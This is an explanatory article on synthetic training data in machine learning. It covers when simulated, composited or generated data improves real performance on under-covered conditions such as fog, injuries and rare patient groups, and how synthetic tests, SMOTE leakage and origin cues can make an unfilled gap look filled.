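# When Synthetic Training Data Fills Coverage Gaps and When It Hides Them

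## What is a coverage gap, and what would count as filling it?

A coverage gap is a condition that a machine-learning model will encounter in use but that its training data represents poorly or not at all. If the developers of a driving system recorded nearly all their video in clear weather, the system has a coverage gap for fog. A language model has one for any language with little published text. Collecting more real data is often expensive and sometimes impossible, so developers turn to synthetic data, which comes from a simulator, an editing program or another model instead of from the world. Some models trained this way perform better in the real condition, while others improve only on tests made by the same method as the synthetic data. A score goes up in both cases, so the two outcomes are easy to confuse.

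### Training and test distributions

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. These examples are a sample from the training distribution, which is all the cases the collection process could have produced, each with its own probability. Developers then measure the model on a test set, which is kept out of training and drawn from a test distribution. If both distributions match the conditions of use, the test score is a fair forecast of how the model will perform there. Researchers call a mismatch distribution shift, and a case is out-of-distribution if it comes from conditions that differ systematically from those in the training data. Fitting the training set does little to constrain how a model handles such cases. For example, it may recognize a car in haze, because the car still looks mostly like a car, but it may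 not.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, put this in a form that is useful here. They treat data as a mixture of domains (a hospital, a camera, a region of the world), give each domain d its own distribution P_d, and write the training distribution as

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of domain d. The test distribution has the same form with different shares. A coverage gap is then a domain whose share in training is zero or close to it, although the model will meet it in use. Koh and colleagues use "domain generalisation" for test domains that are absent from training, and "subpopulation shift" for domains that are all present but in other proportions. They add that a domain present at very low frequency fits neither label cleanly, and fog in driving data is usually like that. The cost of a thin share can be large. One of their models, which classifies land use from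 satellite images, reaches 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

### How developers make synthetic data

A generator is anything that produces synthetic data. A physics simulation, for example, starts from three-dimensional models of objects and computes what a camera, a radar or a robot's joints would register. Compositing adds an object or an effect to a real recording. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) adds fog this way, using a program called Clear2Fog. The program estimates the distance d to whatever each pixel shows and computes the fraction of light that gets through, t = e^(−βd), where β is larger for denser fog. If half the light from a car 50 metres away gets through, a quarter gets through from 100 metres. The pixel's new colour is t times the old colour plus (1 − t) times the colour of the fog.

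Generative image models learn from very large collections of pictures or video and produce new scenes on request. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has one that makes camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data of scenes its cars never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and snow on a street lined with palm trees. For text, developers can machine-translate existing examples into a language that has little training data. They can also have a language model write new examples of whatever the training set is short of, such as dialogues, exercises or documents.

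Synthetic data, in the sense used here, stands in for a condition that the recording lacked. This differs from ordinary augmentation, which nearly everyone who trains image models uses. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual operations: rotating, flipping, shifting and scaling an image, changing its colours or contrast, blurring it, and adding noise. A photograph of a street in clear air still shows clear air after being rotated by ten degrees. The distinction isn't sharp, since computed fog is also an edit to a photograph.

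Two practices recur in this literature. In domain randomisation, developers vary a simulator's lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that, they hope, reality will look to the model like one more variation. In co-training, they train one model on a mixture of simulated and real examples. Neither is guaranteed to work because, as Hofmeijer and colleagues point out, wider coverage in training does not ensure coverage of the conditions of use, since nobody can list those conditions in advance.

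*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also classifies augmentation by where the generator gets its information. Augmentation is bootstrapped when the generator works only from the training set, and external when it draws on something outside, such as another dataset, expert knowledge or a model trained elsewhere. Clear2Fog is external because its law of optics did not come from the clear-weather images. The distinction matters because a generator cannot add information about fog that it lacks.

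### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests an image classifier on 10,000 recorded images, of which 200 show fog (the numbers here are invented). Accuracy is 95% in clear air (9,310 of 9,800 right) and 50% in fog (100 of 200 right). The overall average is 94.1%, which barely reflects the low accuracy in fog. Even raising accuracy in fog from 0% to 95% would raise the average only from 93.1% to 95%.

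Averages do this in practice too. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, visible in the image. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the untreated ones, where the patients are in danger. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes public leaderboards for language models because they seldom break scores down by dialect or by how rare a fact is.

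Suppose the developer of the fog classifier breaks the score down, sees the 50%, and adds synthetic fog images to the training set. Accuracy on new synthetic fog images then rises from 55% to 92%, but accuracy on the real fog images rises only from 50% to 52%.

| Training data | Tested on real fog | Tested on synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 50% | 55% |
| Real images plus synthetic fog | 52% | 92% |

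The cells of this table have established names, although the names come from work in which synthetic data replaces the real training set instead of adding to it. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2022) describes "train on synthetic, test on real" (lower left) and its reverse, "train on real, test on synthetic" (upper right). The upper left cell, "train on real, test on real", is the usual baseline, as in *Synthetic Time Series Generation via Complex Networks* (2026). The lower right cell is training and testing on synthetic data, which according to *Synthetic Data* (2020) is the only option for a researcher who has only the synthetic set. The same work warns that such a model will be applied to real data once it is in use. It also notes that results in the lower left cell depend on the type of model as well as the dataset, since a simple model may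 do equally well with real and synthetic training data while a more flexible one does much worse with synthetic data.

The target condition is the real situation that the synthetic data is meant to cover, which in this example is fog on actual roads. A real test consists of recorded cases of the target condition that were not used to train the model or build the generator. A synthetic test uses cases from a generator, often the one that made the training data. The synthetic-to-real gap is the difference between a model's score on synthetic cases and its score on matching real ones. In the example, this gap has widened from 5 points to 40.

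A gap is filled when performance on the real test of the target condition has risen. Kulynych and colleagues write the same criterion as an inequality. With Q for the target distribution and L_Q for a model's error on it, augmentation succeeds if

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)

where θ_aug is the model trained with the synthetic data and θ_base the one trained without. The synthetic column of the table does not enter into it. A gap is hidden when performance on the synthetic test has risen while performance on the real test has not, or has risen far less. The invented classifier is a case of this. Its two extra points amount to four images out of 200, and a score near 50% on 200 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so there may have been no improvement at all.

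A gap can also be partly filled. If the classifier's score on real fog had risen from 50% to 75%, the gain would be too large to attribute to chance, but the classifier would still be twenty points worse in fog than in clear air. No agreed threshold separates these outcomes, and reporting both columns is more informative than arguing over the label.

To count as filling the gap, synthetic data must also improve the model relative to a matched control, a model that got the same amount of data and training but no synthetic data of the kind under test. Otherwise, the improvement may come only from seeing more images or training for longer.

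### Fog in practice

Mohamed and Huang ran an experiment very close to the invented one. They trained a detector of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on 270,000 clear-weather images, and trained another copy on the same images with synthetic fog of five densities, so the clear-weather model is a reasonable matched control. They scored both models by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. On synthetic fog from held-out scenes, training with fog raised the score from 0.249 to 0.312. On 1,140 images of real fog, the score fell from 0.065 to 0.059.

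By the definitions above, that is a hidden gap, though fog may not be the only cause. The real images came from a different region and camera, and a score as low as 0.065 suggests the detector would have done poorly on them even without fog. Real clear-weather images from the same camera and region would have helped separate the effect of fog from that of the change in camera and region.

In a later experiment, Mohamed and Huang trained their models further on part of the real fog set. A detector that had never trained on synthetic fog then scored 0.255 on the held-back part. One that had first trained on the mixed-density synthetic fog scored 0.249 at the usual learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) and 0.261 at ten times that rate. The 0.261 is a gain on real fog, so it fills the gap a little further. But its difference from 0.255 is about as large as the spread between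 repeat runs at the usual rate, and the same images that showed the higher rate to be best also supplied the score.

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, found the same pattern with a different use of synthetic fog. They trained a network to remove fog from images before an unchanged detector processed them. On synthetic fog, the network raised the detector's mAP from 22.95% to 25.57%, close to its 25.60% on the original fog-free images. On real fog, it lowered mAP from 37.32% to 35.63%. The two sets show different streets, so only the direction of change is comparable between them. A version of the same network with different training data gained less on synthetic fog, reaching 23.79%, but slightly improved the result on real fog, to 38.04%. Choosing between the two versions by their synthetic scores would therefore have selected the one that did worse on real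 fog.

Realistic appearance is also weak evidence that synthetic images fill a gap. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older method, and the viewers judged Clear2Fog more realistic 93% of the time. But when a detector was pretrained on one kind of synthetic fog or the other and then trained on real fog, its scores on real fog were statistically indistinguishable, with the older method nominally ahead.

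### Scarce cases and the need for a test

Synthetic data is most useful when real cases are scarce, but that scarcity also makes it hard to build a test from real cases. Fog is a fairly mild example. It is unpredictable, and as Mohamed and Huang note, it keeps vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, so each image contains fewer objects to label. They had to divide their 1,140 real images among further training, tuning and testing, which left roughly 170 for the final test.

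A real case used for training can't also be used for testing. A developer with 200 real fog images could test on all of them and get a score with a standard error of 3.5 points, or train on half and test on the rest, which raises the standard error to 5 points. Developers are tempted to test on synthetic images instead because they can generate as many as they need, already labeled.

Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the shortage of real cases that motivates the synthetic data also leaves too few to check it. They see a workable middle ground, since testing takes fewer cases than training. A developer may have hundreds of real cases, which is enough to measure a change large enough to be useful, when training would take thousands. With fewer cases than that, they think nobody can reliably tell whether the augmentation helped or did harm.

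Waymo describes its generated scenes both as preparation for its driving system and as a "more rigorous safety benchmark". One scene shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. There may be no recorded lidar data of such a street anywhere to check either use against.

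## Where can synthetic data get information that the training set lacks?

Waymo's generator can draw a flooded cul-de-sac that none of the company's cars recorded, so anything it gets right about floods came from a source other than those recordings. Synthetic data meant to fill a gap needs a source of information about what is missing, which Kulynych and colleagues call the augmentation source. In bootstrapped augmentation, this source is the developer's own training set (the base data), and in external augmentation it is something other than that set. If the base data comes from a distribution P of clear-weather images and the target distribution Q consists of foggy ones, the augmentation source has to contain information about fog.

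### Generators fitted only to the training set

Suppose two worlds look identical in clear weather, but fog is white in one and orange in the other. A developer who photographs only clear weather would collect the same pictures in both worlds, fit the same generator, get the same synthetic images and train the same classifier. The developer could not learn from any number of these images which world the classifier will work in.

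The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, makes this general. Let X be the facts of interest, D the training set and Z the trained model. If training has access to X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. A generator placed between D and Z is one more processing step, which can lose information about X but can't add any. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a pipeline "information-closed". Further material, such as a second dataset or a grading program, opens the pipeline only if it carries information about X that D lacks. A grader that learned everything from D leaves it closed.

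A similar result holds for statistical estimates. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample has at most as much Fisher information about an unknown quantity as the original sample. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine that quantity. Suppose a weather record shows fog on 20 of 200 days. The estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. A generator fitted to the record can produce 20,000 days, and a program that treats them as real will report a standard error of about 0.2 points. But the generator took its fog rate from the same 200 days, so the true standard error is still about 2.1 points.

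Bootstrapped augmentation can still be useful. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the benefit as regularisation, in which the generator smooths the data, making estimates less erratic but adding some bias. For instance, a classifier trained on few images may rely on incidental details of those images, and generated variations can reduce that reliance. The improvement levels off because more synthetic samples remove only the sampling error, not the error that comes from the generator.

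Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured how much this smoothing improves accuracy. They trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of image classifier on six datasets, without pretrained weights, and tested the classifiers on real images from the same datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding one generated image per real one raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 85.4% to about 89% with three of the generators. With the same three, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a stronger classifier on this data, fell from 94.9% to between 94.3% and 94.5%.

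The larger training sets also gave the classifiers more training steps, so the model trained on real images alone is not a matched control. For a closer comparison, Kua and Song used ordinary augmentation instead, adding the same number of cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of real images. That brought the transformer to 87.6% and ResNet-18 to 95.1%. Generated images raised the score of the transformer, the weaker classifier, by 1.1 to 1.5 points more than ordinary augmentation did, but they helped ResNet-18 less than ordinary augmentation. Ordinary augmentation also matched most of the largest gains in the study, except on a set of skin-lesion images, where it took ResNet-18 from 78.4% to 80.4% and the best generator took it to 82.8%.

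Generators also get worse as their training data shrinks. Kua and Song compared classifiers' error rates on real and generated images, and took the largest difference as a sign of how far the generator was from reality. For one diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image step by step), this difference rose from 17 to 50 points on CIFAR-100 when the generator learned from only a fifth of the images. It also had less training in that case, which may explain part of the rise. This is a problem for filling coverage gaps, because the generator has few examples of the condition it needs to reproduce.

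The loss compounds if developers train each new generator on the previous one's output. Researchers call the result model collapse, and rare cases disappear first. Suppose 2 of 1,000 training images show fog, and each generator reproduces the frequencies in its training set perfectly. A new set of 1,000 images will contain two foggy ones on average, but it has a 14% chance of containing none, and then no later generator can bring fog back. The chance that fog has vanished is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten, while a condition present in half the images has almost no chance of vanishing. Actual generators may lose rare cases faster. Kua and Song cite a study by Wang, Schmedding and Huber that traced the weak value of generated CIFAR-10 images to rare kinds of picture that the generators left out. The usual reply is that developers can keep the real data. If the original 1,000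 images stay in every training set, the two foggy ones stay too, so fog may become a smaller share of the data but can't disappear.

### Can computation create information?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started from the rules and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules fit on a page, and by the data-processing inequality, self-play added no information to them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shows a fault in the usual measures of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would immediately see everything the rules imply, but an actual learner has to work out the consequences, which gives it something new to learn from. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset,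 and shows that computation can increase it.

This seems right, and it explains why a simulator can be useful even if its equations fit on a page. But computation can only derive what its inputs imply. It can produce any legal chess game from the rules, but it can't work out the colour of fog from photographs taken in clear weather. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee a gain on any particular out-of-distribution task.

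### External sources

Synthetic data can get missing information from a physical law, which can hold in conditions that nobody photographed. Clear2Fog, for example, uses a law of optics to turn clear-weather scenes into foggy ones. But that law covers only how light fades, so a busy street stays busy in the foggy version, although real foggy streets tend to be emptier.

Three-dimensional models supply the shapes of objects from every angle. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, rendered models of ten kinds of object with random distances, surfaces, lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on 12.8 million of these images scored 98% on new renders and 25% on real photographs, where guessing would give about 10%. Strong ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and colour changes, lowered the score on renders to 96% but raised the score on photographs to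 43%. When Tang and Jia instead kept doubling the number of renders, accuracy on renders became nearly perfect, but accuracy on photographs almost stopped improving. The classifier evidently learned something about real objects from the shapes, but the renders also looked different from photographs in ways that more renders could not correct. Robot simulators combine such models with laws of motion, and either can introduce errors.

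Pretraining on a large part of the web exposes a generator to fog, floods and most kinds of aircraft, and its synthetic data can include some of this information. Kulynych and colleagues give a less obvious example from the training of image generators. Web captions often omit what a picture shows, so Betker and colleagues used a captioning model to write new ones. Image generators trained on the new captions followed prompts more closely. The outside information came from careful descriptions used to train the captioning model.

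Unlabeled images of the target condition are another source. A generator can learn from photographs of foggy streets what fog looks like there, though the photographs don't show what the faint shapes in the fog are.

Information can also come from the verdicts of a checker that rejects wrong examples. Suppose a language model writes arithmetic problems with solutions, 60% of them correct, and a program recomputes each answer and discards the wrong ones. The remaining solutions are all correct, although no person wrote them. If the program misses one wrong solution in twenty, about 3% of what remains is wrong. But a checker can only filter the examples it receives, so if an image generator never produces a foggy image, the filtered data won't contain one.

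### A bound on error in the target condition

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many people's email and then used by someone new. For a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

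where ε_T is error in the target domain, ε_S is error in the source domain, d is the divergence between the two, and λ is the best joint error. A further term, omitted here, allows for estimating d from a finite sample. To see what the terms mean, let the source be synthetic fog, let the target be real fog, and let the classifier decide whether an image contains a pedestrian (the numbers are invented).

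The source error is the classifier's error rate on synthetic fog, say 5%. A synthetic test measures this term and neither of the others.

The divergence counts only the differences between synthetic and real fog that could matter to the classifiers under consideration. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 2% of synthetic images but on 22% of real ones. Training on synthetic images hardly distinguishes between them and might produce either, although they behave quite differently in real fog. The difference between the two rates is 20 points. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers, so this term is 20% if no other pair has a larger difference.

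The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two domains that any single classifier can achieve. If the best classifier gets 2% of synthetic images and 4% of real images wrong, λ is 6%. The upper bound is then 5 + 20 + 6 = 31%, and the actual error in real fog may be far lower.

Developers can roughly estimate the divergence from unlabeled images by training another classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the divergence. They can't estimate λ this way because it depends on the correct labels for real fog images. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in most practical problems, but when it is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to work.

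The same theory covers mixtures of real and synthetic data. If a developer gives weight α to error on real fog and 1 − α to error on synthetic fog, the weighted error differs from the error on real fog by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example, this bound is 26 points with synthetic images alone and 13 points with equal weights. Raising the weight on real images lowers the bound, but a handful of real images gives a noisy estimate of the error, so the best weight depends on how many real images there are and how large the divergence is.

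### Wider coverage with wrong labels or physics

Suppose a generator makes images indistinguishable from real images of fog, so that the divergence is zero, but labels 30% of them wrongly. On each mislabeled image, a classifier can't match both the generator's label and the true one. Its error rate against the generator's labels and its error rate against the true labels must therefore add up to at least 30%, and more images from the same generator won't lower that minimum.

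Wrong physics can have the same effect. A driving system might judge a car's distance partly by how much fog has faded it. If the simulator uses half the true value of β, the term for fog density in Clear2Fog's formula, a car with half its light blocked by fog is 50 metres away in the simulation but 25 metres away on the road. A model that learns the simulated rule will place real cars at twice their true distance. Simulating more streets, cars and distances would only spread the error to more situations.

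*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) defines a measure for one form of this problem, in which a developer generates extra examples of a rare class. Let η(x) be the true probability that a case with features x belongs to the rare class. The generator's validity is the average of η over everything it produces. Suppose it produces 1,000 examples, all labeled as rare, and η is 0.9 for 600 of them and 0.2 for the other 400. Its validity is 0.62, so about 380 of the labels are wrong. An example close to known rare cases is likely to have the right label but adds little information. An example far from those cases could add more, but the training set contains little evidence about its label.

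### Generated images compared with retrieved ones

If a generator was pretrained on a large collection of images, a developer might do better to train on relevant images from that collection than on generated ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. For each of five recognition tasks, they built one training set by prompting Stable Diffusion and another by retrieving matching images from LAION-2B. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on each set separately.

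On a test of aircraft types, accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised it to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. These scores come from fitting a simple final layer to the benchmark's own training images. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images required half a million generated ones, and adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. Generated images did not beat an equal number of retrieved images on any of the five tasks.

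Wrong details were part of the reason. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong engines or wheels. Geng and colleagues had kept only the 30% of images that CLIP rated closest to their class names, so filtering by that rating did not reliably remove these errors. They also ran retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion to add the generator's blurs and other artifacts. Any amount of this processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but the altered photographs were still better training data than fully generated images. Both the artifacts and the wrong content seem to have done harm.

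The CLIP model in this experiment had already been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved photographs added little new data. Selecting the relevant ones still raised accuracy by almost 18 points. This supports Finzi and colleagues' point that what a learner extracts from its data can matter as much as what the data contains. Some of the benefit that people attribute to synthetic images may likewise come from choosing a relevant subject.

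Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training images are private, and it finds nothing if they include no picture of the target condition. Geng and colleagues suggest that a generator could be most useful for combinations missing from its training images, but they did not test this.

### Trauma images

In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied images of injuries, which common image collections hardly cover. They had 362 photographs of 211 subjects (actors and medical manikins made up to look injured) for training robots that assess casualties after a disaster. Staging the injuries yielded only 8 to 16 usable photographs per four hours of work, while each generator they ran themselves could produce 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of processor time.

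The five tasks were to recognize severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. Zhang and colleagues set aside about 30% of the subjects for testing and expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class by various methods. One, AugMix, alters existing photographs without a generative model. The seven generative methods included a network trained only on the trauma photographs, several versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to them, and an OpenAI image model given only prompts.

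None of the seven methods consistently beat AugMix. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier end to end, its recall (the share of each class's cases it identified, averaged over classes) with the OpenAI images ranged from 26.9 points below AugMix to 4.7 points above. The most consistent method used an adapted Stable Diffusion to make variations of real photographs. It beat AugMix by 1.2 to 9.3 points on four tasks and fell 0.9 points short on the fifth. Each test had only about 110 images, some classes were rare, and the published standard errors don't account for the choice of test images. The study is weak evidence against any one method, but it does show that none gave a dependable gain.

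Another experiment suggests why. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked about 50 good images from each of five generative methods and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. Depending on the method, recall was 11 to 45% higher on these synthetic images than on matching real ones. The real photographs had dirt, bad light and awkward angles, while the generated ones tended to show a clean, typical injury. A classifier learns little from examples it already gets right. Choosing images by hand may also have favoured easy ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection could be biased.

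Scarcity alone does not explain the result. In a larger collection of weld photographs, expanding 500 real images per class to 2,000 gave a recall of 80.5% with AugMix and between 75.4% and 77.8% with the five generative methods.

### Under-represented patients

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on medical images and used them to produce more pictures of under-represented groups. In dermatology, the labeled images came from the United States, but the generator also learned from unlabeled images from Australia and Colombia. When the labeled set contained at most 100 images of patients of the less common sex, adding synthetic images improved the detection of three high-risk skin conditions, including melanoma, by 27.3% on the American test and 63.5% on the Australian one. It also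 made the difference between the sexes 7.5 times smaller on the Australian test.

The outside information here came from unlabeled images of the populations on which Ktena and colleagues tested. They trained the generator on those images, but the comparison models did not use them. The result therefore shows the combined value of the images and the generator, and another way of using the same images might have worked as well.

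In a second task, finding cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital, the best model trained with synthetic images was 48.5% more accurate than a model trained without augmentation. But it was only 3.2% more accurate than a model trained on real slides with randomly altered colours. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and a developer who knows this can supply most of the missing variation by altering colours, with almost no extra work.

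For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on one public database and tested on another, without giving the generator any images from the second. Synthetic images raised the average score for five conditions by 5.2% and reduced the difference between the sexes by 44.6%. Kulynych and colleagues credit the success of this work to external information, but that explains the dermatology result much better than the X-ray result. Ktena and colleagues describe their generators as a form of regularisation and suggest that synthetic images make classifiers rely less on accidental correlations. A classifier that stops using a misleading cue from one hospital can do better at another without learning anything about the second. That would be a real gain, but it depends on the disease looking much the same in both places.

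## How can a test make an unfilled gap look filled?

The gain on a synthetic test and the gain on real cases differ by however much the synthetic-to-real gap has changed. Let S be a model's score on the synthetic test, R its score on the real test, and D = S − R. If Δ stands for the change when a developer adds synthetic data to the training set, then

ΔR = ΔS − ΔD

In the invented fog example, the classifier gained 37 points on synthetic fog but only 2 on real fog, so D, the difference between the two scores, grew by 35.

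A developer who reads a synthetic gain as a real one assumes that D stayed the same. D can be large without doing harm. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, synthetic trauma images were easier to classify than real ones, but a constant difference of that kind would cancel out when a developer compares two classifiers. Synthetic gains mislead when something in the training or the choice of model makes D grow.

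### Training and testing with the same generator

Suppose a developer fits a generator to 20 photographs of foggy streets, 18 of which happen to contain a bus. The generator will put buses in most of its foggy images, and a classifier trained on those images may learn to recognize fog partly by the bus. That rule works on new images from the same generator, so S rises even though the rule fails on most real streets.

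*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) measured this effect by fitting several generators to the same real data and training a small neural network on the output of one of them. A test split from that generator overestimated the network's performance on held-out real data, while an evaluation using several generators slightly underestimated it. The paper describes the overestimate as a form of data leakage, because the network copies the generator's overfitting, which is also present in the test set.

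Developers often have a practical reason for testing this way. *CytoDiff* (2025), which generates microscope images of cells, combined real and synthetic images in its test sets because using only real images would have left as few as three or four per class. But the score on a mixed test is a weighted average of S and R. If nine-tenths of the test images were synthetic, the fog classifier would appear to gain 0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 2 = 33.5 points.

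Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that a flexible enough classifier can have almost the lowest possible error on synthetic data and almost the highest possible error on real cases outside the region the generator covers. Even unlimited synthetic data can't rule this classifier out, because the classifier differs from the ideal one only where the generator never produces anything. The result holds even if synthetic cases are, on average, extremely close to real ones.

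To show that a classifier can do well on synthetic images and still fail on real ones, Odunlami and colleagues used four recent image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from captions. They then trained a classifier on the synthetic images with correct labels and on the real images with swapped labels. It misclassified about 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the real ones.

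Odunlami and colleagues point out that nobody would train that classifier by accident. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic images alone, real and synthetic error rose and fell together, with an r² as high as 0.92 for one generator. This is reassuring for a developer comparing network designs. But all 90 networks learned from synthetic data. A developer trying to fill a gap compares a model that had synthetic data with one that did not, and D is much more likely to change in that comparison.

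Luck in training also matters. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues moved the synthetic points gradually away from the real ones. At one distance, the best training runs still made no avoidable errors on real points, while the worst did no better than guessing. A developer could not tell which kind of run they had from its success on the synthetic points.

### Synthetic copies on both sides of the split

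A public database called TPEHGDB holds 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Researchers who wanted to predict preterm birth from these recordings often balanced the two classes with SMOTE, a method that makes new examples of a rare class. SMOTE takes a rare case x and a similar rare case x′, and places a new case at a random point between them:

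x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u between 0 and 1

Balancing the database takes 224 synthetic preterm cases. If a researcher creates them before dividing the data into training and test sets, about 85% of the preterm cases in the test set will be synthetic, and many will lie close to cases in the training set. The recorded preterm cases in the test set won't provide a real test either, because SMOTE used them as starting points and the training set contains near copies of them.

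Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, suspected this mistake in 11 published studies, most of which reported near-perfect results. They rebuilt each study's method and compared the results of oversampling before the split with those of oversampling after it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing) for the six studies that published this measure for all recordings.

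| Classifier and year of study | Published | Re-run, oversampling before split | Re-run, oversampling after split | Re-run, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2013 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, 2015 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, 2015 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
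| Quadratic discriminant analysis, 2018 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Vandewiele and colleagues came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before splitting the data, so they inferred that the original researchers had done the same. Oversampling after the split raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.11 across the 11 studies, and most were still close to chance.

Applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate a test score even when there is nothing to learn. In one experiment, researchers generated 10,000 random points and labeled a random tenth of them positive. A classifier scored 0.95 on the supposedly held-out points when they applied SMOTE before the split, and 0.48 when they applied it after.

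One reviewer called these errors quite obvious, but several of the studies had appeared in high-profile journals. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) later described a way to catch such errors without rebuilding anything. The method checks whether any set of right and wrong answers on 38 preterm and 262 term recordings could produce the published scores.

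Image generators can cause the same leak if a developer makes variations of every photograph before setting some aside for testing, or adapts a generator to photographs later used for testing. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-editing model to real pictures of camouflaged military vehicles and avoided this leak by keeping those pictures out of the test set.

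### Synthetic origin as a clue to the label

Developers usually add synthetic data only where real data is scarce, so whether an image is synthetic can become a clue to its label. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of landbirds, 950 on land and 50 on water, and 1,000 photographs of waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land (the numbers are invented). A classifier could do well using only the background. To prevent this, the developer adds 900 synthetic images of landbirds on water and 900 of waterbirds on land. All four groups now have 950 images, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

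But the background and the image's origin together predict the type of bird well. Every synthetic image with water shows a landbird, while 95% of the real images with water show a waterbird. A classifier that detects traces of the generator can combine the two clues and label 97.4% of the training set correctly without using the birds themselves. It would score 100% on a synthetic test of landbirds on water and zero on a real test of the same group.

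Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that adding synthetic images to a biased real set cannot remove this kind of clue, because it does not change the proportions among the real images. The theorem shows that the clue exists, but whether a model uses it depends on how easily the model can tell synthetic images from real ones.

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to train in two stages, first on a balanced synthetic set and then on the real set. Within each stage the images are either all synthetic or all real, so the model can't use an image's origin to predict its label. They compared this with two ways of mixing the synthetic and real data, using photographs of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class had its usual background. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of animal and background on which the model did worst.

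| Training method | Real test | Synthetic test | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images added only to the rare groups | 59.5% | 68.7% | 9.2 |
| Balanced synthetic set added to the real set | 48.9% | 80.7% | 31.8 |
| Synthetic set first, then real set | 72.6% | 89.2% | 16.6 |

A developer with only the synthetic test would prefer the second method to the first. The second method scores 12.0 points higher on that test, but its D is 22.6 points larger, so it scores 10.6 points lower on real images. The real-image scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviations are 8.2 and 5.8 points), so the second method may not be worse on real images, but there is no sign that it is better.

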